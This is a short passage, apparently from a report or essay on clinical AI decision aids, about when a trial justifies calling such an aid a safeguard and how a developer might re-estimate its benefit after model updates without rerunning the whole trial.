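A result that met these requirements would justify calling the aid a safeguard for the kind of clinician, task and AI version in the trial. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests as systems change. Repeating the whole trial after every update would be impractical. Instead, the developer could audit the new version's wrong answers and re-estimate the aid's benefit by applying the new mix of evidence to the old trial's results. The developer could then recruit clinicians again only if the estimated benefit shrank.
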